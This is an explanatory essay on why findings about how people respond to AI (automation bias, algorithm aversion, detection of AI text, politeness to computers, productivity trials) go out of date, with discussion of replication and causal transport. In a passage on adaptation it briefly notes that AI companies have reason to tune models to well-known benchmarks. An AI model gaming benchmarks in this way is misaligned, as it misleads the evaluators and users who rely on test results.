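# Human-subject findings about AI that change as people become familiar with it

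## How a finding about people and AI can go out of date

Psychologists, computer scientists and political scientists run experiments to learn how people behave around artificial intelligence, such as whether they follow its advice, whether it changes their minds, and whether they can recognise its writing. Developers, employers and regulators rely on the findings, often years later. But each experiment used a particular system and participants with a certain amount of experience of AI, and both the systems and people's experience of them have since changed. Someone who took part in a chatbot study in 2019 had probably never used a chatbot that could sustain a conversation, whereas many of the people a researcher could recruit today use one every week.

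A *time-indexed finding* is a result about people that researchers report together with the date of measurement, the system used and the participants' experience. *Familiarity* is how much a person has used or encountered AI systems and their output before the study. *Temporal validity* is how well a result from one time holds at a later time. A finding *decays* when it was once correct but becomes a worse guide to the present because people, systems or the population have changed. The political scientist Munger (2019) used the word for social science in general in *Knowledge Decays*, and thought the problem was worst for research on online behaviour.

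### Four kinds of finding

*Automation bias* means following an automated system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call these errors of commission and errors of omission. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, and many examples now come from medicine. In the trial behind *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group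 whose recommendations had no planted errors. Because the second group had good AI advice rather than none, part of the gap may be help that the first group missed. The researchers give the dates (20 June to 15 August 2025), the model and the participants' training, so the finding is properly time-indexed.

*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human advice over equally good or better machine advice, and *algorithm appreciation* is the reverse preference. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 1,050 people the same four medical exchanges. Each person was told that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or the two working together. People rated the answers as more reliable and more empathetic when they believed a physician alone had written them, but no easier to understand. Participants in a follow-up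 study were also less willing to follow advice with an AI label, yet they were about as likely to save a link to the supposed AI service as to the human one (18.5% against 19.3%).

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than the ordinary persuaders did and 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

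Detection studies test whether people can tell synthetic content from human work. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who seldom or never wrote with language models identified 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about half of the human ones, roughly what guessing would achieve. The five who often wrote with them identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled few human ones. The sample was very small, and the researchers had recruited four of the five frequent users because they resembled an early top scorer, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

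### How to read an effect size

Reis and colleagues used a seven-point scale and Hackenburg and colleagues used a hundred-point one, so their raw differences cannot be compared directly. *Cohen's d* puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Here, a negative value means that people judged AI less favourably than a human or used it less.

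A typical effect size for algorithm aversion is d = -0.2, which means that the average rating in the AI-advice group is a fifth of a standard deviation below the average in the human-advice group. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about 58% of the human-advice group lies above the AI-advice average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If one person is chosen at random from each group, the one with human advice gives the higher rating about 56% of the time. The two groups therefore overlap almost entirely, and it is hard to tell from a single rating which label the person had seen.

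An experiment yields only an estimate of d. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study at the same time with new participants. For small effects and two equal groups of n people, it is close to √(2/n). With 350 people per group, as Reis and colleagues had, it is about 0.076. A *95% confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For d = -0.2 with 350 people per group, the interval is -0.35 to -0.05, so every value in it indicates aversion. With 50 per group, the interval is -0.59 to 0.19, so the same estimate is compatible with strong aversion, no effect or mild appreciation. The reliability result from Reis and colleagues, with the sign reversed to match the convention here, is d = -0.28, with an interval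 from -0.43 to -0.13.

Comparing results from two dates takes more data than most people expect. Suppose someone repeated that study in 2029 with equally large groups and found d = -0.10. The estimated aversion would be almost two thirds smaller, but the data would still be consistent with no change. Because both estimates are uncertain, the change of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.107 and a 95% interval from -0.03 to 0.39, which includes zero.

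Researchers pool studies in a meta-analysis partly to address this problem, but the pooled average can also go out of date. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of d = -0.21. The studies span two decades, and aversion fell over that time to nearly zero in the most recent years, so the average describes the present poorly. A *living meta-analysis* can track such changes because researchers update it as new studies appear. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the chance involved in sampling participants, not change over time. *Drift variance* accounts for that change by expressing, as a variance, how much the true size of an effect is expected to shift per year.

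### What changes after a study ends

A finding can go out of date as people gain experience, and sometimes a little experience is enough. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told immediately after each guess whether it was right became more accurate and better at recognizing when they were unsure. People seldom get such feedback in everyday use, so they may learn more slowly from ordinary familiarity, or learn the wrong things.

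AI systems also change, often while keeping the same name. Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, point out that "AI" meant something quite different in 2015 from what it meant in 2025. On persuasion, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, and that those that faced professional debaters could not match them. Both results could have been correct and still be useless as a guide to the systems of 2026.

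A finding can also go out of date because the mix of people whom researchers can recruit changes, even if no individual does. Many studies draw on paid online workers. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that its sample from Prolific, a recruitment platform, may have been unusually familiar with generative AI, because Prolific participants tend to know more about technology than the public and because the study's title had advertised the subject. Some online workers now also answer with a chatbot's help. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers after 2022 than before. Published estimates of how common the practice is range from 0% to 35%, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026).

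The type of participant can matter as much as the date. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with those that did not. Many of the positive results came from crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. If researchers moved from crowd workers to professionals over a decade, measured automation bias would fall, but experience with AI would not be the cause.

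### When people and systems pull in opposite directions

A detection experiment with two generations of GPT models shows two of these changes happening together. In *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), each participant read a short story, such as one about a lie or a misunderstanding, and then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Some participants had to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. About 1,900 people judged GPT-4's answers, and another 1,900 judged GPT-5's. The study measured sensitivity, written d′ (a different quantity from Cohen's d), where zero means guessing.

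| Task | GPT-4 answers | GPT-5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Pick out the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |

People found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's, but only partly because they were closer to human writing. A simple statistical model using features such as length and punctuation still separated GPT-5 answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. People left much of this information unused, and many still treated length as a sign of AI, which had worked well for GPT-4's long answers but no longer worked for GPT-5's.

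Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers. They had stopped using length as a cue and paid attention to dense punctuation and the absence of typos. So improvements in the system made detection harder while experience seems to have made it easier, and the averages show only the net result. The evidence for the effect of experience is weaker because it comes from comparing heavy users with light ones, who may differ in other ways. Heavy users also had no advantage when asked to pick out the human. A cleaner test needs a *frozen stimulus*, which is test material or a system version that researchers keep unchanged so that they can test later groups on it.

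Experience with one AI system also does not always carry over to the next. One expert in the study by Russell and colleagues detected 86.7% of the articles written by GPT-4o but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, and none when the researchers had o1-Pro disguise its style. This expert had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four experts continued to perform well.

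### Decay, fading and error

People who rely on a finding may be disappointed even if it hasn't decayed, because sometimes a treatment's effect on each person fades. Hackenburg and colleagues took their second rating straight after the conversation, and some of the shift in opinion may well have gone a few weeks later. Fading depends on how long ago a person received the treatment, whereas decay depends on the year in which the treatment is given. If a conversation in 2026 loses half its effect within a month, and a conversation in 2030 does the same, the effect fades but the finding has not decayed.

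The *novelty effect*, a response caused by a thing being new to the person, connects fading and decay. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) notes from earlier work that engagement with a new tool often drops once the novelty has worn off. This drop is fading when it happens within one user. Once most of the population has been through it, a new study will find few people who can still have a first reaction, and the old finding about first reactions has decayed as a guide to the public.

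Other results were never true, or never as large as people believed. Munger gives an example from research on prejudice, where a meta-analysis of more than 500 studies found that contact between groups reduces prejudice strongly and in much the same way everywhere. When later researchers kept only 27 randomised studies, the effect was weaker and depended more on circumstances. The better study designs can explain this difference without any change in human nature. In principle, repeating a study under its original conditions would distinguish error from decay, because only a finding that was once true would reappear. The original materials may survive, but participants who have never encountered a chatbot are getting hard to find.

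Changes in study methods can also make an effect appear to decay. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so before attributing a decline over the years to a change in people, researchers should check whether the studies also became more realistic.

### Why effects do not always shrink

Algorithm aversion has declined as AI has become more familiar, but some other effects reverse instead of fading. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced judges took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, while experts had learned that humans make more mistakes and took it as a sign of AI.

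Findings from different years can conflict for reasons unrelated to time, though. An influential 2015 paper reported algorithm aversion, while a well-known 2019 paper reported algorithm appreciation. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies in which Lu and co-authors attribute such conflicts to context, specifically whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they feel the decision calls for personal treatment.

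Automation bias may well grow with familiarity. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People who have had months of good advice are therefore poorly prepared to notice when the advice is wrong. Trust can also rise without good reason. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports experiments in which crowd workers, and then computer science students, came to believe over a session of about 20 minutes that a text-sorting system was becoming more accurate when it was not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which those with a more favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Automation bias could therefore increase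 as algorithm aversion fades.

People's overall accuracy can stay about the same even as their judgments change. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Over about a year, the members became more suspicious overall. They wrongly labeled more of the genuine items as fake and probably caught more of the fakes, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

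## The argument that social knowledge expires

In *Social Psychology As History*, Gergen (1973) argued that findings about people go out of date because social psychologists describe their own period rather than discovering lasting laws, as physicists do. Their theories rested mainly on acquired dispositions, which change when the culture does. People can also learn about the findings and change their behaviour in response, which Gergen called an enlightenment effect. For example, someone who learns that bystanders seldom help when others are present may make a point of helping next time. Gergen pointed out that one way to protect findings from this effect would be to keep them secret from everyone but an elite.

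Research on AI is very exposed to this problem. If newspapers report that readers can recognise AI prose by certain overused words, writers will delete those words and developers may train their models to avoid them, so publicising the finding will have helped to make it obsolete. Learning about a weakness does not always remove it, though. Planted errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan who had received AI training. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the training helped.

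Critics such as Schlenker and Manis replied that a general theory can account for enlightenment effects by stating that people behave one way if they do not know of the finding and another way if they do. Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, answered that a theory which keeps gaining such conditions eventually becomes untestable, presumably because its defenders can blame any failure on a condition that nobody had listed yet. The problem lies in adding conditions after the fact. The critics' solution works if researchers state the conditions before the next test, because they can then still turn out to be wrong.

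### Karpf and "Internet time"

Cultures usually change over decades. In a 2012 article on research methods in "Internet time", David Karpf, who studies politics online, wrote that the Internet could change during a single research project. It was spreading and gaining new capacities at an unprecedented rate, but many of the best research methods assumed that other conditions would stay the same.

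Karpf points out in *Why Understanding the Digital Citizen Proves So Difficult* that a television from 1950 works in much the same way as one from 2000, but the Internet of 2019 bore little resemblance to that of the 1990s. His example is the political scientist Robert Putnam's warning, in *Bowling Alone*, that the Internet was contributing to a decline in community life. Later studies found that it often strengthened people's offline ties. Putnam may still have been right at the time, because going online in the 1990s meant sitting at a desktop computer that tied up the phone line. If so, the later studies show only that his claim had stopped being true. This explanation is possible, but it is also a convenient defence for any claim that fails a later test, and nobody can tell whether it is correct without comparable measurements from the 1990s.

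The pace of change can vary. By 2019 Karpf was asking whether Internet time was slowing down, and Munger acknowledged that the Internet might be approaching maturity in the West, but chatbots came into wide use a few years later.

### Carrying a result from one place to another

Munger turns the worry into a formal argument. He starts from a model by the economists Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, who wanted to use the results of job training in one place to predict its effect in another. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the training and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers compare averages among people who share characteristics, written X.

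To apply those averages to a new place, researchers need people with the same X to respond alike in both places. In symbols, D ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X, where D is the place and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". They also need *overlap*, which Munger calls the support condition. This means the study must have included every kind of person who lives in the new place. Formally, δ < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 − δ for some δ above zero, so both places contain people at every value x. The treatment must also be the same in both places, or any differences between versions must be unrelated to how people respond.

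When all of this holds, the prediction is a weighted average:

effect in the new place = Σₓ (effect in the study among people with X = x) × (share of people with X = x in the new place)

Suppose that labelling advice as AI-written lowers its rating on a seven-point scale by 0.4 points among people who have never used a chatbot, and by 0.1 among people who have. In a city where 30% have used one, the average drop is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 points. In a city where 80% have, it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. Researchers can calculate the effect in the second city from a survey of chatbot use, without repeating the experiment there.

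### A variable with no past

Generalizing a finding to a later date differs from generalizing it to another city, because a researcher can survey the other city before making a prediction about it but cannot yet survey people in 2030. Reiss (2017) distinguishes between asking whether bread that has nourished a person until today will nourish them tomorrow and asking whether bread is safe for another species, and notes that most discussions of external validity (whether a result holds outside its study) leave out time.

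Munger argues that all our results come from the past, that we can only use them in the future, and that the future will have characteristics that did not exist when we collected the data. The overlap assumption therefore fails, and no method that only reweights old data can guarantee a correct prediction.

Munger's main example is censorship. Governments could once secure favourable media coverage by censoring the press. This stopped working around the time of the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s, because enough people had camera phones and Internet access. In every study of censorship from before the mid-2000s, smartphone ownership was either undefined or zero for everyone. Even a thousand such studies from a hundred countries would have given researchers no data on how censorship works when people have smartphones. Munger compares these researchers to Bertrand Russell's chicken,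 which concludes from long experience that the farmer's visits bring food because it has not yet seen Christmas, when the farmer kills it.

The same argument works with "has used a chatbot" as the new variable, meaning a chatbot that can sustain a conversation. Suppose a 2012 study of machine advice, in which all participants were non-users, found an effect of −0.4 points on a seven-point scale. If 80% of the population are now users, and non-users still respond as they did in 2012, today's average effect is 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × (the unknown effect among users). A rating on this scale can move by at most six points in either direction, so the average effect could be anywhere between −4.88 and +4.72. Assuming that using chatbots shifts the effect by no more than half a point narrows the range to between −0.80 and 0, but all of the extra precision comes from that assumption.

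The condition about treatments also fails, because "advice from a machine" in 2012 came from a very different machine than it would today. Keeping the stimulus fixed would solve that problem, but not the problem of the missing users.

I think the weakest part of the argument is that it counts too many things as new variables. New things appear constantly, and most of them have no influence on how people respond to advice. Munger accepts that only the variables that affect the outcome matter, but says researchers cannot know in advance which ones those will be. He also concedes that it would be extreme to say all old knowledge becomes useless, because one can reason from the most similar past case. The formal version also assumes that nobody can predict the new variable from the old ones, which is doubtful for chatbots, since age and occupation probably predict who uses them. But predicting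 who uses chatbots would not make the old study applicable, because it does not tell us how using them has changed people.

### Which studies a changing world calls for

Munger argues that how researchers should respond depends on whether the effect on each kind of person is stable and whether the population's make-up is stable. He illustrates the four combinations with the incumbency advantage, the extra votes that politicians win because they already hold the office.

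A single study is enough forever if the effect and the population are both stable and the sample covers every relevant kind of person. Munger thinks this is never true of human behaviour, only of sciences such as chemistry and physics under ideal conditions.

If the effect changes while the population stays the same, researchers have to repeat the study often, each time with a sample that covers all the relevant groups. For example, the incumbency advantage might shift because voters start to care more about national politics than about their local representative.

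If the effect is stable but the population changes, researchers need to track demographics and frequently study representative samples. Reweighting an old estimate can help until a new group enters, such as the first Asian incumbents in a place where all earlier incumbents were white or black.

When both change, which Munger considers normal in social science, he calls for frequent studies on a representative panel that researchers keep up to date. A panel follows the same people over time, so it can show whether individuals have changed or different people have taken their place. Researchers also need new theory to decide whom to recruit. In Munger's example, the location of a politician's constituency had no known bearing on the incumbency advantage until broadband reached some areas before others.

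Reactions to AI belong with this last combination, and the practical difficulty is the word "frequent". Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* discusses large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, one of which replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. The researchers ran that experiment in 2020 and published it in 2023, but in the summer of 2021 Instagram had switched to a much more heavily algorithmic feed under pressure from TikTok. The published results therefore described an earlier version of the platform, on which nobody could repeat the experiment.

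### The reply from Jang and colleagues

In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) responded to Munger's 2023 version of the argument. They quote its central contradiction: applying a result requires knowledge of the target, the target is in the future, and we cannot have knowledge of the future. They agree that this would be troubling if research succeeded only when a causal estimate was guaranteed to carry over, but they object to that standard.

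They point out that even a randomised experiment depends on assumptions. To define an effect at all, researchers normally assume that one participant's treatment does not influence another's outcome and that the treatment has no hidden variations. People also predict what a light switch will do by assuming that its mechanism stays the same, and nobody finds this unreasonable. So if making assumptions disqualifies a prediction, it also disqualifies the original experiment. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, though some assumptions are safer than others. An experimenter can keep participants apart and give them all the same text, but cannot control what people will have experienced by 2030.

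Jang and colleagues also argue that an estimate can be useful even if it does not carry over. They borrow an example from Herbert Simon, who described the germ theory of disease as advice to look for a microorganism, which is useful even though many diseases do not involve one. The detection experiment with two GPT models may have produced knowledge of this kind. Its exact accuracy figures will not apply to the next model, but people may well rely again on cues that worked for the previous one. Such knowledge is less useful to a regulator who has to set a numerical threshold.

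Their best point, in my view, is that many findings decay because people learn and adapt, which researchers can study. Munger treats the speed of decay as unpredictable, and they agree that some changes are. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models which worked in the short run would fail later, largely because people adjust their behaviour. Publishing hospitals' death rates for surgery is believed to have harmed sicker patients, in part because hospitals looked better if they treated healthier ones. AI companies likewise have a reason to tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Gergen's enlightenment effect is another example. In all these cases, someone who considered what people knew and stood to gain could have guessed the direction of the change in advance, though probably not its size.

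Lucas thought such predictions were possible only when the observer and the people observed share a view of the shocks to come. Jang and colleagues admit that this is a demanding condition, but they reject the premise that we can know nothing about the future. They think researchers can hold reasonable beliefs about how a process works, even if they cannot fully verify them, and they call such beliefs "gnosis", hence the title. They do not give a worked example in which such beliefs correctly predicted how an effect would change.

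### Transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had already developed a formal way to state such beliefs. Their theory of *transportability*, set out in a 2014 paper, deals with applying a causal result from one population to another. The researcher draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks each variable that might work differently in the new population. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming it works the same way in both. The researcher then uses mathematical rules to check whether the old experiment, combined with observations of the new population, is enough to calculate the effect there. In the simplest case, that effect is the weighted average given above.

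The theory cannot supply data on people who did not exist, but a diagram can sometimes show that researchers do not need those data. Suppose that using chatbots changes how people respond to AI advice only by changing how capable they think AI is. People already disagreed about how capable AI was in 2012. If the old study recorded their opinions and included both sceptics and enthusiasts, researchers could account for the effect of chatbot use by reweighting the study's results to match opinions today.

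The assumption could easily be false. Regular users may also have learned, for instance, that chatbots sometimes invent references, which would affect how they treat advice whatever they think of AI in general. Researchers could check by comparing users and non-users who rate AI as equally capable. If the two groups respond differently, the diagram is wrong. Researchers would still need a new study the first time, but a mechanism that passes the test might help with the next new technology.

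Munger dismisses transportability in a footnote. He considers the assumptions that Pearl and Bareinboim list as sufficient "so stringent as to be useless", though he allows that he may not have understood the mathematics and says he would welcome a convincing empirical demonstration. He does not identify an error in the mathematics. His own argument suggests the better objection that researchers have to draw the diagram before they know which variables will matter. Pearl and Bareinboim could accept this, since they derive only what follows if the diagram is right.

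### How fast does a finding change?

None of these writers believes that old data alone can guarantee a prediction. Applying an old finding today requires assumptions about why people responded as they did and whether that reason has since changed. For example, better machines should reduce algorithm aversion if people distrusted machines because they had seen them perform badly, but may make little difference if people want a human to take responsibility.

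The theoretical argument does not establish how large the resulting errors are. A new variable can break the overlap condition without changing the effect. Munger thinks that most social science, apart from research on online behaviour, has more pressing sources of error. He uses r for the pace of change but does not estimate it for any subject. He defines r as the shortest time in which a new variable appears, but then says it rises when change speeds up, which would make more sense for a rate. Soon after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Munger wrote that he believed many of the causal questions researchers ask are beyond what they can know, but that he had "not yet shown rigorously" that this was so.

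The studies he cites give mixed results. Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to study how the sex of a couple's first two children affects whether they have more. Models with data from more than 50 of these combinations could generally predict the others without bias, though a strictly enforced two-child policy would have made these predictions wrong. Allcott had data on 508,000 households from ten repetitions of the same programme around the United States, but the error in extrapolating to other sites was still about ten times the standard error. This error came from differences between places, not years, but it shows that a standard error can greatly understate the uncertainty about a new setting.

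*Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* calculates how much the uncertainty about an effect could grow over time under stricter or looser assumptions. It uses the Wasserstein divergence, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become another. This allows a new kind of person to count as close to an old kind, so the old and new populations do not need to overlap fully. In the paper's empirical example, effects varied over time by more than the reported statistical uncertainty. Such calculations can help researchers decide how far to discount an old result, but they require some evidence of how quickly effects of that type tend to change. The most direct way to get that evidence is to repeat an old experiment. When researchers did this with a well-known finding that people are polite to computers, the effect did not reappear.

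## Old experiments run again years later

When researchers repeat an old experiment and find no effect, that alone does not show whether the effect has faded or the original finding was wrong from the start. The second study may also have missed a real effect by chance, or changed a detail that mattered. Recruiting more people makes a chance miss less likely, and copying the original closely avoids most changes in detail.

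What the researchers copy also matters. A *direct replication* follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a *conceptual replication* tests the same idea with different materials. With technology, the two can give opposite results and both be right, because people's familiarity with a machine changes over time. A desktop computer that talks about its own performance was a novelty in the early 1990s but is not one now. Researchers who use a desktop again are therefore testing people who are more familiar with it, whereas those who choose a machine as novel today as the desktop was then keep the novelty roughly constant.

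### Are people polite to computers?

People usually give kinder feedback about a teacher when the teacher asks in person than when someone else asks. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. They found that people did, and the result became central to the *computers are social actors* (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that experience with computers should not change this, because human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially.

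Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reported a direct replication from 2022. The 132 participants came from a Dutch university's database and were 23 years old on average. A desktop computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. The computer had supposedly chosen the facts to suit what the participant already knew, but everyone saw the same ones. It then gave a 12-question multiple-choice test. The questions had no correct answers, and the computer told everyone that they had got the same eight right. It also praised its own teaching while going through the answers.

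Participants then rated the computer's performance from 1 to 9 on 21 items, with adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". Seventy-four people did this on the computer they had just used, and 58 on an identical one in the next room. As in the original, the computer had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I", so that nothing obvious would prompt a social response.

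In the original experiment, which had only about ten people per group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the 2022 repeat, it was 5.7 on both. The difference in 2022 was d = -0.03, where a positive value would mean politeness, shown by higher ratings on the same computer. With groups the size of those in 2022, the 95% interval runs from about -0.37 to 0.31. The new data rule out an effect close to the original in size, but not a small one.

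Heyselaar also checked how much people's answers varied, because polite answers tend to vary less than honest ones. In the original study, the typical spread was 2.0 for answers given on the same computer and 2.5 for those given on the different one. In the replication, it was 2.2 and 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Was the original effect ever that large?

The original statistics imply a d of about 1.6, which is very large for social psychology. With ten people per group, however, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.94. If the true effect had been 0.2, a study of that size would have had roughly a 7% chance of a significant result, and any such result would have been almost five times the true effect or more. When journals mainly publish significant results, the first published estimate from a tiny study is likely to be too high,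 and a later study will find a smaller effect even if people have not changed.

The original result is less likely to have been pure chance because it appeared in two experiments. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) found that people were polite to text-based computers in one experiment and to computers that spoke in the other. However, the same research group ran both experiments, and each had a very small sample of 30 people.

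### The explanation by familiarity

Heyselaar thinks the effect was real but has worn off. The original participants used computers every day, but mainly for word processing and e-mail, so a computer that did anything social was new to them. On this view, CASA applies only to "emergent" technology, so social responses to today's chatbots and robots could disappear within a generation, and products that depend on those responses could stop being useful.

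If the original effect was real, the replication counts against the claim that experience makes no difference. It is weaker evidence that familiarity caused the change, because the experiment did not compare people with more and less experience of computers. A proper test would need participants who differ widely in experience, and Dutch people in their early twenties do not.

Heyselaar also points to a pattern in earlier studies. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Novelty explains this pattern only if chatbots were already familiar in 2003 and robots went from novel to familiar in about five years. Gergen's complaint about conditions added after the fact applies here, since almost any failure can be attributed to the technology no longer being new.

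Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines, because people today may assume that computers share everything over a network. The ratings fit this explanation rather well. If people had simply stopped being polite, one might expect both groups to give ratings as low as those of the original's "honest" group, but both gave slightly higher ratings than its polite group. This comparison is only a hint, since it spans two countries and almost three decades. The original experiment also had a third group that filled in the questionnaire on paper. Repeating that condition might have helped settle the matter, because participants wouldn't expect their written answers to reach the computer. Heyselaar left it out because paper and screen could produce different answers for other reasons.

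A study with robots is harder to reconcile with the familiarity explanation. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, had 107 people talk briefly with a robot and then evaluate it on the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. A robot that holds a conversation was presumably new to most of them, so if novelty produces politeness, the people who answered on the same robot should have given the best ratings, but they did not. However, with about 36 people per group, the study could easily have missed an effect of d = 0.3, and Leichtmann and Nitsch list low statistical power among its problems.

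FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the robot study as the only replication of the 1999 paper and marks it "failed". Anyone relying on the entry would miss the 2022 replication, which was larger and much closer to the original, and might not realise that the "failed" one used robots.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue instead, in *Building a Stronger CASA*, that people have learned habits specific to machines and now apply them as automatically as they once applied the rules for dealing with people. They note that the share of American households with a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. If they are right, experienced users would carry old habits over to a new machine, which fits the robot result better than Heyselaar's account does. They also count a 2018 study of mobile phones as support for CASA, when phones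 were already among the most familiar devices. But unless researchers specify the habits in advance, this theory can also explain nearly any result.

Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the 2022 replication. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, and suggests that robots may no longer be emergent. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts that the effect has disappeared for desktop computers but expects it for chatbots, because they are still emergent and send stronger social signals. Nobody has said how many people must use a technology, or for how long, before it stops being emergent, so a chatbot designer cannot use the theory to predict when the effect will end.

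The effect may always have been much smaller than reported, or familiarity may have removed it. These studies fit the first explanation at least as well as the second, and both could be partly true. The difference hardly matters to someone designing a desktop program in 2026, who should not count on politeness in either case. It matters a great deal for predicting how people will treat chatbots in 2035, because only the familiarity explanation implies that today's responses will fade.

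### A chatbot study repeated after seven years

Chatbot research now faces the same problem over a much shorter period. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) is a near-replication of a 2019 study by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen on customer-service style. The original study tested whether a chatbot that writes in an informal, personal style (a "conversational human voice") gives people a stronger sense of dealing with someone (social presence). It also examined whether this improves people's attitude to the brand, and whether it matters if they already know the brand.

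The new study replicated the main finding that the conversational style increased social presence, which in turn improved attitudes to the brand. Effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and brand familiarity had no significant effect. The new study also measured whether the style made the chatbot seem warmer or more competent, and found no significant overall effect on either. The 2019 study did not include these measures, so these results are not failures to replicate.

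The effects may be smaller because people have become used to chatty chatbots, or simply because first estimates tend to be too high. Chatbots have also changed, and people who use fluent ones every day may be less impressed by a friendly script. The research team wrote a checklist for future chatbot studies based on the difficulties it met.

### METR's trials with software developers

Trials of AI tools at work measure whether the tools save time. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the best-known of these for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take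 with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The outcome was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. After adjusting for the forecast difficulty of the tasks, Becker and colleagues estimated S at +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

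A year earlier, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had given 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The different settings are a likelier explanation for the gap between the two results than AI becoming less useful while the tools were improving. The open-source developers were working on large projects they knew extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Paradis and colleagues had warned that a result from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 might not hold for other tools or later dates.

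METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

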